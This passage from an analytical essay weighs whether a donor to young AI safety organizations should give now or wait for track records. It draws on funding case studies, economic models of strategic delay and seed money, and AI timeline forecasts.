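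The donor should also be pleased if the answer is sometimes yes. DeepMind's negative result probably saved other researchers a lot of time, and a team willing to publish a negative result about its own favorite method is probably trustworthy in other ways. A donor who counts only successes would have rated that team lower for publishing it.

### The example with weaker evidence

How much all this noise matters is easy to work out for the two organizations. Let a be the probability that a productive organization has a good result within the year, and b the probability that an unproductive one does. If both organizations are certain to survive and look identical today, then

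value of information = 9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (a − b) = 1.89 × (a − b).

The 9 is how many more units of good a productive organization produces than an unproductive one, and the 0.3 and 0.7 are the chances of each type. Only the difference between a and b matters, so good results can be common or rare as long as productive organizations have more of them.

| Good result if productive | Good result if unproductive | Waiting is worth | Gain over giving now | Waiting pays if the discount factor is above |
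|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.59 | 51% | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.65 | 26% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.27 | 15% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.89 | 5% | 0.95 |

The second row is the original example. In the last row, an unproductive organization is almost as likely to have something to show as a productive one, and waiting is worth 3.89 units instead of 4.65. Waiting is then only 5 percent better than giving immediately, down from 26 percent, so the donor should give immediately if a dollar loses more than about 5 percent of its value over the year, even though neither organization is in danger of closing.

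In the last row, the correlation between having a good result and being productive is 0.09, about what NIH reviewers and venture capitalists achieved from a first look in the studies of early judgment. In the original example, it is 0.48. A donor who expects to gain 26 percent by waiting is therefore assuming that she will learn about five times as much from a year of results as experts can usually learn from a proposal. That is optimistic but possible for the testing group, particularly if she asks the engineers who use its tests. For the training program, the last row is probably closer to the truth.

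The value of waiting also depends on what the donor is unsure about. Suppose an organization is productive only if its people are competent and its agenda matters, and a year of results shows for certain whether its people are competent but nothing about whether its agenda matters. If one in three young organizations is competent and nine in ten have an agenda that matters, the chance of being productive is 0.3, as before, and waiting is worth 5.50 units. If instead nine in ten are competent and one in three has an agenda that matters, the chance is still 0.3, but waiting is worth only 3.97 units, because almost every organization turns out to be competent and she learns very little from the results.

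Most founders who have a sensible plan and a first grant are probably competent. A donor who mainly doubts whether anyone should be testing models in this way, or training people for policy jobs, can therefore expect to learn little from another year of the organization's results. She would do better to spend a few weeks now reading critics of its agenda.

The donor doesn't need good evidence about both organizations, however. Suppose the testing group's results are as informative as in the original example, while a year tells her nothing at all about the training program. She can fund the testing group if it has a good result, which gives her 6.40 units, and otherwise fund the training program, which is still worth 3.70. The testing group has a good result 35 percent of the time, so waiting is worth

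0.35 × 6.40 + 0.65 × 3.70 = 4.65 units,

exactly as much as when she could judge both. But this works only if she is willing, 65 percent of the time, to give $100,000 to a training program that she knows no better than she did a year ago. A donor who has spent the year waiting for a track record may find that hard to do.

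## Whether young organizations survive without early money

A donor can learn from an organization's track record only if the organization survives long enough to build one. In the example with closures, each organization had a 50 percent chance of surviving the year without the donor's money, and giving now was better if that chance was below about 63 percent. The 50 percent was invented, so applying the example to real decisions requires knowing how often young AI safety organizations survive without a grant.

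### Counting closures

Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI safety organizations founded since about 2020 that have closed, merged or shrunk, or an explanation of why they did. The closest source is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists 70 organizations doing technical work, with the year each started and, for a few, the year it closed. Excluding a duplicate, 56 started in 2020 or later, and the list marks only one of these as closed, a research group at New York University.

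That survival rate is almost certainly too high. The author found the organizations with an AI research tool and then visited their websites, a method likely to miss groups whose websites are gone. A companion list of 45 policy and other nontechnical organizations has no column for closures. It leaves out the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, and neither list includes Arkose.

A better count would need a definition of closure. Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, moved most of its staff in 2023 to Elicit, a new company that makes an AI research assistant. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, written by someone who spent part of spring 2026 mapping the field for MATS, compares this to theft from Ought's donors. A reply estimates that Ought spent about $10 million in total and got $8 million back by selling its shares in Elicit, money Ought can now spend on its mission.

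At the other extreme, the same notes describe many websites that people launched enthusiastically and then abandoned. Including them would make young organizations in the field seem far more likely to fail than they are. AISafety.com keeps what *Map of AI Safety v2* calls a graveyard of discontinued projects. Somebody could turn it into a proper count by adding founding dates, budgets and reasons for stopping.

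The donor wants to know how many young organizations would close without her grants. She couldn't learn this even from a perfect count of closures, because the count would reflect all the grants that funders made. If only 5 percent of young organizations close each year, that could mean they manage well on little money, or that funders nearly always fund them in time to prevent closure.

### An organization that lost its funders

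The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and had ten staff by January 2025. That May its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless it raised more money. It needed $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. The $100,000 in the example would have kept it open for about three more weeks.

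The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed for lack of funding, according to its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*. But it is a poor example of an organization that failed for lack of early money. Green-Lowe says that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and that he spent about 80 hours finding and hiring someone but only about one hour raising that person's salary for the year. He chose the team's size on that basis, and then funding fell by more than half.

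CAIP had a track record by the time its funders left. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and in three cases an office had accepted its edits to a draft bill, though none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe unsuccessfully approached eight funders and individual donors, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. He says none offered a specific criticism. They told him that other opportunities looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

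A former employee who wrote about the closure was less inclined to blame the funders. Several people who knew the funding world had told him that CAIP had mostly caused its own troubles. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two of the founding team had left early. He still thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy, which they worry can make AI safety a partisan issue. He said nobody really knows whether CAIP's work made a difference.

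The published accounts of CAIP are consistent with two explanations. Its donors may have done what supporters of early funding recommend, which is to pay for a start and stop if the results disappoint. Or they may have let a good organization fail because of its reputation among people who hadn't looked at it closely.

### The collapse of FTX

Some organizations lost funding for reasons unrelated to their work. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, paid for the Future Fund, a large new source of AI safety grants in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. Grantees could no longer count on further payments, and those who had already received money had to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators demand past payments back to repay its creditors.

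The training program AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case FTX money was clawed back. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, it also froze a year's salary for three staff in June 2023. The person who ran its operations had to leave, and the other two organized the ninth edition as volunteers. They had asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, but it declined, and it gave the same answer to at least one other organization they knew of.

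AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers enter the field, fared worse. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 from FTX's Future Fund, $200,000 from SFF and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The organization shut down a year later.

The director of AI Safety Support explained in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that the organization ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. The fund was itself short of money but hadn't told him. He had also been talking to someone who could have funded a whole year but hesitated because the fund hadn't decided and might know of a problem. By the time the director learned the reason for the delay, he was burned out and no longer wanted to run the organization even with full funding.

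The collapse of FTX is the closest thing AI safety has had to an experiment on early money, because its grantees didn't cause it. A researcher could compare those grantees with similar organizations that had other funders and see how many in each group were still working three years later. The researcher would have to trace every grantee, including those who quietly took other jobs. The two cases here aren't enough to draw a conclusion, especially since one organization closed and the other kept going.

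### How AI Safety Camp kept going

AI Safety Camp wasn't young when FTX failed, but it still came close to stopping. It had run eight editions for 251 participants by the time its organizers appealed for money in late 2023. In January 2024, they wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they wouldn't run a tenth edition without funding. The camp's finances have been erratic since then. Most of the figures below come from Remmelt Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* and his later updates. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records the SFF grant.

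| Period | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth edition | $99,000 from SFF for stipends, nothing for salaries | Two organizers worked as volunteers |
| Tenth edition | $189,000 spent | Three organizers drew salaries, and some participants got stipends |
| Eleventh edition appeal | $45,115 raised toward a goal of $300,000 | Enough for about 25 projects, but not for a third organizer |
| 2025 | $200,000 from SFF, $110,000 of it in matching funds | One donor gave $40,000 toward the twelfth edition |

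Ellen also reported that the organizers eventually found money for back pay. He says they often don't understand why the camp gets a large grant one year and very little the next.

Some of the funders' doubts are public. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the people leading its projects were markedly weaker than in earlier years and was excited about only a small fraction of the teams. The organizers admit that they spent little time explaining their views to funders, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy online can't have helped. Austin Chen offered the eleventh edition $1,000 and was puzzled that others weren't more interested. He wondered whether the lack of money was causing the organizers to leave, and whether their leaving was in turn keeping funders away.

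So a track record didn't protect the camp from running short of money. It survived because two people agreed to work unpaid for a while and because the program could shrink. The organizers estimated that a minimal version would cost $58,000 and a normal one $313,000. For the eleventh edition, they thought $15,000 would let them support ten projects and keep the ability to run a full program later.

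But shrinking makes an organization's track record worse. The $58,000 version of the camp left organizers no time to support teams after their projects began or to evaluate the program. A donor who watched the camp get by on that budget would have learned that its organizers were persistent, but little about what the camp could do with proper funding.

### Organizations that started on very little

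Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, grew at least partly out of small early grants. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher there, says AI Safety Camp got him into the field and that the project he worked on at the camp still influences Apollo's research. The project's first grant after the camp was $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Apollo started in 2023 and had about 19 staff by 2025. The camp later counted six of its alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders.

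Bushnaq doubts that any other formal program could have replaced the camp for him. But the grant funded a research project, and Apollo was founded later. Its founders were clearly capable and might have found another way into the field.

AI Standards Lab began as a project at the camp, where volunteers started helping to write European technical standards for AI. Ariel Gil, who works at the lab, guesses that without the camp he would have started working in the field full-time at least a year later. He thinks promising projects can often start with volunteers and then find funding more easily once they have some results. But donors had paid for the camp that brought these volunteers together. CAIP also began with volunteers, but most of them left soon after it made its first professional hires.

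These stories show that an organization can start without a grant, that one with a long record can nearly fail, and that one with generous early funding can close within two years. They can't show how often any of this happens, because people make public appeals when they are in trouble and write about their successes, but a founder who gives up after one rejection does neither. The people who run an organization also usually think it deserved the money, and funders rarely explain publicly why they disagreed.

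A threat to close is also hard to learn from. The camp said it would stop without donations, and donors gave, so nobody found out whether it would have stopped. Most importantly, funders choose whom to support, so if funded organizations last longer, that might be because of the money or because funders picked the stronger ones.

### Applicants just above and below the line

Researchers in other fields have found a way around that last problem. Suppose a funder ranks a hundred applications and can fund twenty. The twentieth and twenty-first are probably about equally good, but only the twentieth gets a grant. If applicants just above the line do much better in later years than those just below it, with no such jump between, say, the fortieth and forty-first, the grant probably caused the difference.

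This works because reviewers can't rank similar applicants precisely, which makes review scores a poor guide for the donor but also makes it nearly random which applicants near the cutoff get funded. The method only shows what a grant does for those applicants, however. The top applicant might have found money elsewhere, and the lowest-ranked one might have wasted it.

Howell (2017) used this method in *Financing Innovation* to study small firms that had applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent. It also increased patenting and revenue, and it helped most when the firm had trouble raising money elsewhere. The second-stage grants, of up to about $1 million, had much less effect.

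These results support small early grants more directly than any evidence from AI safety does. The firms seem to have used the money to build prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. Howell concluded that the grant probably didn't attract investors by acting as a seal of approval. In the terms used for the example, the grant paid for endogenous learning, which other funders then used.

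A first-stage grant nearly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, from about 10% to 19%, but most firms with a grant still got none. The government spent roughly $1.7 million in these grants for each additional firm that got venture capital. Firms without it can also survive for years on their sales, which policy nonprofits usually can't do.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined grants for Dutch researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. Applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff went on to receive more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it. The study found no sign that the winners' achievements with the first grant explained the gap, so winning seems to have been an advantage in itself.

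Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterward. Early money can therefore determine who lasts even when nobody runs out of it, because some people take a rejection as a sign that they should do something else. Arkose, for example, closed before its money ran out.

The Dutch result also poses a problem for a donor who waits for a track record. If the testing group wins an early grant and the training program narrowly misses one, the testing group may have an impressive list of funders two years later, even if the two were equally good at the start. She would do better to judge both groups by their work rather than by who has funded them.

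*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who had barely won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health with 623 who had barely missed one. A near miss raised the chance that a scientist would permanently disappear from the agency's grant system by more than 10 percentage points. But over the next five years, about 16 percent of the papers by those who remained were among the most cited 5 percent in their fields, compared with about 13 percent for the winners.

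The near-miss group may have done better because its weaker scientists gave up. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the least successful winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-miss group still did better. They suggest that the setback itself made people work better. Whatever the reason, waiting looks more attractive if organizations that survive a year with little funding are better than average.

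That finding doesn't apply directly to a nonprofit with four months of money. Most of the scientists had university jobs, so they rarely lost their salaries straight away when they missed a grant, and they could improve the proposal and apply again the following year. If the testing group's three engineers go without pay from March, they will probably be working somewhere else by summer, and the group won't exist to benefit from what they learned from the setback.

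The three studies make it likely that early money has lasting effects on who stays and who raises more, but they give little support to the idea that most good applicants disappear without it. The loss among the American scientists was around one in ten, far below the 37 percent annual closure rate at which giving now becomes the better choice in the example. Small nonprofits are surely more fragile than university scientists, but how much more is a guess and depends on the organization.

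### Which organizations can wait

The most fragile young organizations have full-time staff who depend entirely on grants and can't do their jobs without one another. CAIP is a good example. Green-Lowe decided against cutting the team because its two lobbyists already had to cover all 535 members of Congress and needed policy experts and organizers to support them. The $20,000 seed grant that keeps an organization open for a year in the example would have funded CAIP for less than five days.

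CAIP was also harder to rescue than most organizations. Its legal type left it free to lobby, but in the United States gifts to such organizations aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't make them. CAIP couldn't easily have paused either, because congressional staff change jobs and forget people. A lobbying group that closes for a year has to rebuild relationships that took it two years to form.

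Other organizations can wait for funding by starting part-time. A researcher can test an idea in the evenings, and AI Safety Camp's participants work on their projects alongside a degree or a job. This suits small research questions better than work that requires being in Washington during business hours. It also favors founders with savings or undemanding jobs, who aren't necessarily the best ones, and even they can't continue indefinitely. Before the tenth edition, the camp's organizers reported that they had no personal savings left to run another one unpaid.

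A university can provide salaries, offices and computing while a research group gets established, and several groups on the 2025 list of technical organizations are professors' labs. But a university can also close a group that has money. The Future of Humanity Institute, which pioneered research on risks from advanced AI, spent almost two decades at Oxford. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* reports that the university faculty that housed the institute stopped it from raising funds or hiring from 2020, then declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

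A new group can also use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations on its behalf and handles the accounts. This saves the group the cost and delay of setting up its own charity, and makes it easier to stop and restart. After AI Safety Support closed, its director started a fiscal sponsor called Ashgro, which received SFF's 2025 grant for AI Safety Camp. Using a sponsor reduces the early money a group needs, but the group still needs money for salaries.

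The training program in the example is more likely than the testing group to run short of money, but it may also survive a shortage better. It could run a course online in the evenings with volunteer teachers, while the testing group has to keep engineers who could earn several times as much at an AI company. But if AI companies are willing to pay for tests, the testing group has a source of income that the training program lacks.

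The donor doesn't need both organizations to be safe. Suppose one is certain to last the year, and the other has only a 50 percent chance without her money. If she waits, she can compare them half the time, and otherwise she funds the survivor:

0.5 × 4.65 + 0.5 × 3.70 = 4.18 units.

That is 13 percent more than the 3.70 she can expect by giving now. In this example, waiting is never worse than giving now if one of two equally promising organizations is sure to survive and a dollar does as much good next year. She can raise the expected value further, to 4.46 units, by giving $20,000 to the fragile organization, if that is enough to keep it open, and holding back the other $80,000.

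To find out which organization is the fragile one, she could ask each of them what its staff would do if no grant arrived before its money ran out. Any organization that wants a grant has good reason to say it would close, so she should ask for details: who has another job to go back to, who would work part-time and for how long, what the smallest useful version of the program would cost, and which other applications are still undecided. An organization that has thought seriously about running out of money can usually answer these questions.

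## Whether donors can learn from grants that others make

Suppose the testing group and the training program have both applied to other funders. If those funders pay for both, the donor can keep her $100,000, read the results and choose next year. All her learning is then exogenous, and waiting is worth 4.65 units of good, compared with 3.70 for giving now. But the other funders may be waiting too. If nobody gives and neither organization can continue unpaid, there will be no results, and her money will do only 1 unit of good elsewhere.

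If q is the probability that other funders pay for both, and both close otherwise, then waiting is worth

4.65q + 1.00(1 − q).

This is more than 3.70 only if q is above about 0.74. In the earlier example with closures, a survival probability of 0.63 was enough, because one organization could survive when the other closed. If the same few funders decide about both, she is more likely to lose both at once.

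Kelsey Piper of Vox reported a broader version of this worry from Julia Wise, then president of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give every year. Wise saw a case for waiting in causes that are still poorly understood, since something better might turn up within a few years. But she thought donors should respond to limited evidence by funding research. She said "we could be waiting for a long time" if everyone waits for somebody else to pay to find out what works.

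Her objection is about what donors do as a group. Suppose ten donors have $100,000 each and the two organizations could use all $1 million, but both will close this year unless they each get at least $20,000.

| What the ten donors do | Total good |
|---|---|
| All give now | 37.0 |
| All wait, and both organizations close | 10.0 |
| One gives $50,000 to each organization now, and nine wait | 45.6 |

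In the last row, the donor who goes first does 3.70 units of good with her own gift, while each of the others does 4.65. A donor who wants her own gift to do as much good as possible will therefore hope that someone else goes first. But if nobody else will, a donor who cares about the total should be glad to, because the others can learn from her grant. Going first raises the total by more than 35 units, nearly ten times what her own gift achieves directly.

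### Why everyone might wait

*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies investors who delay to watch each other. In a recession, an investor who finds a promising project has some reason to think the economy is recovering. She would be more confident if she knew that others had found projects too, but she can't tell until they invest.

Suppose two investors think there is a 50 percent chance that the economy is recovering. Each has a 70 percent chance of finding a project if it is and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. A project costs $6 million and returns $10 million in a recovery, but nothing otherwise. An investor who finds one therefore puts the chance of a recovery at 70 percent and expects to make $1 million. If she knew that the other investor had found one too, she would put the chance at 84 percent and expect to make $2.45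 million. If she knew that he hadn't, she would put it at 50 percent and not invest.

She thinks there is a 58 percent chance that he has a project. If he were certain to invest in it immediately, she could wait and follow him. Waiting would be worth $1.42 million, or $1.28 million if delay costs her 10 percent. Both are more than $1 million, so she would wait. But he would reason the same way, and if both waited, neither would learn anything.

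If they behave alike, the only stable outcome is that each invests immediately with a probability of 78 percent, which makes investing and waiting equally good. Each then expects $1 million, the same as if they couldn't see each other, so the losses from delay cancel out what they could have gained from watching. When both have projects, there is about a 5 percent chance that both wait, take each other's inaction as bad news, and never invest.

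Chamley and Gale found that when there are very many investors, almost nobody invests at first, and then investment either surges or collapses. It can collapse even when the projects would have paid off.

AI Safety Support's potential donor similarly took the Long-Term Future Fund's delay as possible bad news, when the fund was only short of money.

Chamley and Gale's investors learn only from one another's decisions, whereas donors can also learn from what a grant produces. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) examines a situation closer to theirs. It starts with the "two-armed bandit," a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, and adds other players whose experiments she can learn from. Because everyone benefits from each experiment, each player is tempted to leave the experimenting to others.

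Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out a simple version. The safe option has a known return. The risky one, which could stand for a new research agenda, produces occasional breakthroughs if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A single breakthrough proves that it is good, and the longer the players go without one, the more pessimistic they become. If N players cooperate, they should give up when the probability that it is good falls to

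p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs].

Here s is the return on the safe option, g is the average return on the risky one if it is good, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which one player has breakthroughs. Suppose s is 4, g is 10, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and a player working on a good agenda has a breakthrough every two years on average. A single player should give up on the risky option when the probability that it is good falls to 10 percent, and five cooperating players should give up when it falls to 2.5 percent.

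But five players who each look after their own returns typically give up when their estimate of the chance that the agenda is good falls to 10 percent, just as a lone player would. If their estimate starts at 30 percent, they will abandon a good agenda 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if they cooperated.

Bolton and Harris also found an effect in the other direction. A player may experiment more now because doing so leads others to experiment sooner, and she can learn from their results. Keller and colleagues don't find this effect, because in their model one breakthrough settles the question. One good result settles very little in AI safety, so a donor has some reason to hope that her early grant will lead others to make grants she can learn from.

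### How donors differ from the players in these models

The players in these models want returns for themselves, whereas donors who share an aim count one another's successes as their own. Donors who agreed about everything would behave like the cooperating players. But donors can agree on the best organization and still disagree about the second best, in which case each would prefer that another donor fund the best one.

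GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she can give her money elsewhere, so Bob has a reason to hide his plans, and Alice has the same reason to hide hers. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* adds that if each relies on the other to give, the charity they both like best may get nothing.

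GiveWell recommends that Alice and Bob be honest and each pay half. In 2014, it also had to advise Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which was about to give more than all the individual donors combined. Good Ventures announced its grants before the individual donors gave. If it had waited until the end of the year and topped each charity up to its target, an individual's choice of charity would have made no difference.

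*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong and overlooks how much larger Good Ventures is. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that Alice could fund the first charity and Bob the next best one they can agree on. That seems better if they trust each other's judgment, since both charities get funded and neither donor has to hide anything.

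The assumption that everyone sees the results is only partly true in AI safety. Anyone can read the testing group's reports, but outsiders will learn what became of the training program's alumni only if someone publishes that information. Otherwise, they have to guess from whether the program's funders renew their grants, much like the investors in Chamley and Gale's model.

AI safety also has a few very large funders rather than many similar ones. In the summer of 2026, Manifund listed funders that together expected to give very roughly $1.8 billion that year. Coefficient Giving accounted for more than half and Longview for about a fifth. A funder as large as Coefficient gains little by waiting for others, because they would produce much less evidence without it. Coefficient also isn't waiting, and reports committing $352 million in August alone across its technical safety, security and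 field-building work. It is therefore unlikely at present that all funders are waiting to give to the field, but they may all be waiting to fund a particular organization.

### Early gifts that attract later ones

An early gift may persuade other donors to give rather than hold back, because they take it as a sign of quality or because it makes the project look more likely to happen.

In *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, Vesterlund (2002) asked why charities announce large gifts early in a campaign when standard theory predicted that they would gain nothing by it. In her model, half of charities are good and half are useless. The first of two donors can pay to find out which kind the charity is. The second sees only how much the first gave.

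Suppose each donor has $100 and checking costs almost nothing. By Vesterlund's formulas, two donors who know nothing about the charity give about $22 between them, and two who both know it is good give about $67. If only the first donor knows, she gives about $43, which is just enough to show the second donor that she knows, because a donor who hadn't checked wouldn't give that much just to look informed. The second donor then gives a little under $29. The charity receives about $71, more than if both donors had known it was good.

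This works only if checking is easy enough for the first donor to bother. When checking is very easy, a worse outcome can also occur, in which the charity announces nothing and the second donor gives nothing because she relies on the first to check. In *After You*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2003) used a related model and also found that a charity raises more when informed donors go first, because the others copy them.

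List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the effect of early money in a real fundraising appeal. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a new university research center, divided them into six groups of 500, and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the center already had 10, 33 or 67 percent of the price. At each percentage, they also promised one of the two groups that donations would be refunded if the group missed its target.

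| Money already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Average total from a group of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | 3.7% | $15.42 | $291 |
| $1,000 (33%) | 6.4% | $26.12 | $834 |
| $2,000 (67%) | 8.2% | $39.87 | $1,630 |

Raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000 increased donations more than fivefold. The extra $1,700 brought in about $1,340 more per group, or 79 cents per dollar. That is less impressive than a fivefold increase sounds, but it would still be a good result for an early donor.

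The experiment doesn't establish why people gave more. Seed money worked about as well when the letter promised a refund, which is evidence against the theory that it works by reassuring donors that the project will happen, since a refund should already have removed that worry. List and Lucking-Reiley find Vesterlund's explanation promising, though people may also have taken the seed money as a hint about how much to give.

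A mailing about computers is very different from a grant for AI safety. Levin, Levitt and List's *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* describes a somewhat more relevant experiment on more than 5,000 wealthy donors to a university. Signs of a program's quality influenced how much these donors gave. But the donors often took longer to respond than small donors typically do, so an organization with four months of money left may not be able to wait for them.

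Later donors learn from an early gift that someone believed in the organization, but this is useful only if that person had looked into it. Evan Hubinger's support for Timaeus persuaded two other regrantors, but he had mentored its founder. They would have learned very little from a stranger's gift. If the donor wants her $100,000 to attract more money, she should publish what she checked and what worried her, along with the amount.

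### Small donors and large funders

The donor's decision hardly affects an organization with a large backer. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab. Her whole gift would cover about one day of that funding. She can wait and read Redwood's papers next year without making them any less likely to appear.

Her gift to a smaller organization may matter just as little if a large funder intends to fill any remaining funding gap. If Coefficient would cover the rest of the testing group's budget anyway, her $100,000 would save Coefficient $100,000 that it could spend elsewhere, but the testing group would do the same work and produce the same evidence. She should ask Coefficient or the group whether this is the case before giving.

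She is more likely to be a pivotal donor for projects that large funders have turned down or haven't reviewed yet. Coefficient expects to keep declining good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and says staff time is its main constraint. In grantmaking.ai's summer 2026 round, at least 58 projects that reviewers had endorsed received no money from the program. At the average grant size, her $100,000 could have funded three of them.

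A small donor can also be pivotal because of where her money comes from. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to Manifund, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI. If the testing group examines OpenAI's models, it might reasonably refuse the foundation's money and accept hers. Being small is therefore not a general reason to wait. MacAskill advises large donors to save, but he thinks the argument for waiting is weaker for small donors.

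A large funder has more to lose by waiting. If Coefficient postponed all its new grants for a year, many organizations would have less work to show, and every other donor would have less to learn from. Some organizations would find other money or manage on little, but few other funders could replace grants of that size.

A large funder also has more to gain from learning. In the example, a year of evidence about the two organizations is worth 0.95 units to a donor with $100,000. For a funder with $10 million to spend on organizations like these, it is worth up to 95 units, if the organizations can use that much money. Keeping both open costs $40,000 in either case. The large funder should therefore pay for experiments that would use up too much of a small donor's money, since it can't count on anyone else to run them, and it should publish the results.

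### Sharing evaluations

Funders learn a lot that never appears in an organization's track record, such as what referees said and why a proposal failed. If they keep this private, the next funder has to find it out again, and a donor can't tell whether a proposal failed because it got a bad review or because the funder had too many applications. The applicant may not know either, as happened with Arkose.

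Sharing also has drawbacks. A mistaken criticism can damage someone's career, and referees may be less frank if they expect the applicant to read their comments. If funders compare assessments too early, they may end up with one opinion instead of several.

Suppose that an evaluator approves 70 percent of productive organizations and 20 percent of unproductive ones, and that 30 percent of applicants are productive. Three funders could use evaluations differently.

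| How the three funders decide | Productive organizations funded | Unproductive organizations funded | Share of funded organizations that are productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the same evaluator | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Each evaluates separately, and one approval is enough | 97% | 49% | 46% |
| Each evaluates separately, then they share and the majority decides | 78% | 10% | 76% |

If all three funders follow one evaluator, 30 percent of productive organizations get no money from any of them. If each funder acts on its own opinion, nearly every productive organization gets money from someone, but so do about half of the unproductive ones. Sharing opinions gives the best selection, provided that the evaluators form them separately first. These figures assume better judgment than experts tend to show about young organizations. With weaker evaluators, the differences are smaller, but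 sharing is still best.

Separate evaluations take three times as much work, and grantmakers are already short of time. It would be wasteful for every donor with $100,000 to investigate the testing group from scratch. Deferring to a good evaluator makes sense for most of them, but if they all defer to the same one, their gifts provide no evidence beyond that evaluator's judgment.

Donors can't always tell how many independent opinions a recommendation is based on. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) mentions that Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated and endorsed Forethought and are recommending it to donors in their networks. Two endorsements are considerably better evidence than one if the two organizations reached their views separately, but only slightly better if one relied heavily on the other. A donor who then hears Longview's praise repeated by three of its clients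 has learned nothing new.

Funders could make their decisions more useful to others without publishing whole reviews. They could say whether they turned an organization down because they doubted the work, had no money left or never got to the proposal. Apart Research's rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, looks much less damning to a donor who knows the fund was short of money.

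## Whether enough time remains to use what is learned

Suppose the donor waits a year, reads whatever other funders have published, and correctly concludes that the training program is the better organization. Knowing this helps only if $100,000 can still do nearly as much for the program as it could have a year earlier. By then AI may have changed so much that the program's graduates no longer matter, or richer donors may have paid for everything the program needs.

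The discount factor, the value of a dollar given next year relative to one given now, measures that loss. If both organizations are certain to survive, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least about 0.80 (3.70 ÷ 4.65), or 0.76 if she earns 5 percent on her money while she waits.

Several small losses can together bring the discount factor below 0.80. Suppose there is a 9 percent chance that AI makes the gift pointless within the year, and that other donors' gifts and the program's later start each reduce the remaining value by 8 percent. The discount factor is then 0.91 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.77.

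### What AI timelines imply for a one-year wait

Most AI timelines are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) cites an October 2022 forecast from the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2072. By July 2026, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus's list of AGI questions was much earlier, October 2032.

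Some forecasts are slower. Michael Dickens, who writes about when to give, used a median of around 2050 in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, based on a review of older surveys. But his *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) assumed a median of only seven years until the "singularity," which he treats as the point after which his money no longer matters.

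Donors could still have plenty to fund after a system meets Metaculus's criteria for AGI. The donor therefore needs her own estimate of when her money will stop being useful. That could be after AGI, or before it if the important decisions are made earlier.

If the chance of that happening is the same every year, a median of seven years means about 9 percent a year. The discount factor is then 0.91, and waiting a year is worth 4.21 units, still well above the 3.70 from giving now. A median of three years means about 21 percent a year, which makes the two options almost equally good. So if the only drawback of waiting is that time may run out, a one-year wait is worthwhile for anyone whose median is more than about three years away.

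That conclusion depends on getting good evidence, though. The weaker the evidence, the more time she needs:

| Gain from a year of evidence | Lowest discount factor at which waiting pays | Median time left must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (the original example) | 0.80 | 3 years |
| 15% | 0.87 | 5 years |
| 5% (barely informative results) | 0.95 | 14 years |

A donor whose median forecast is seven years should wait for results like the testing group's, but not for the training program's, which she can expect to be barely informative.

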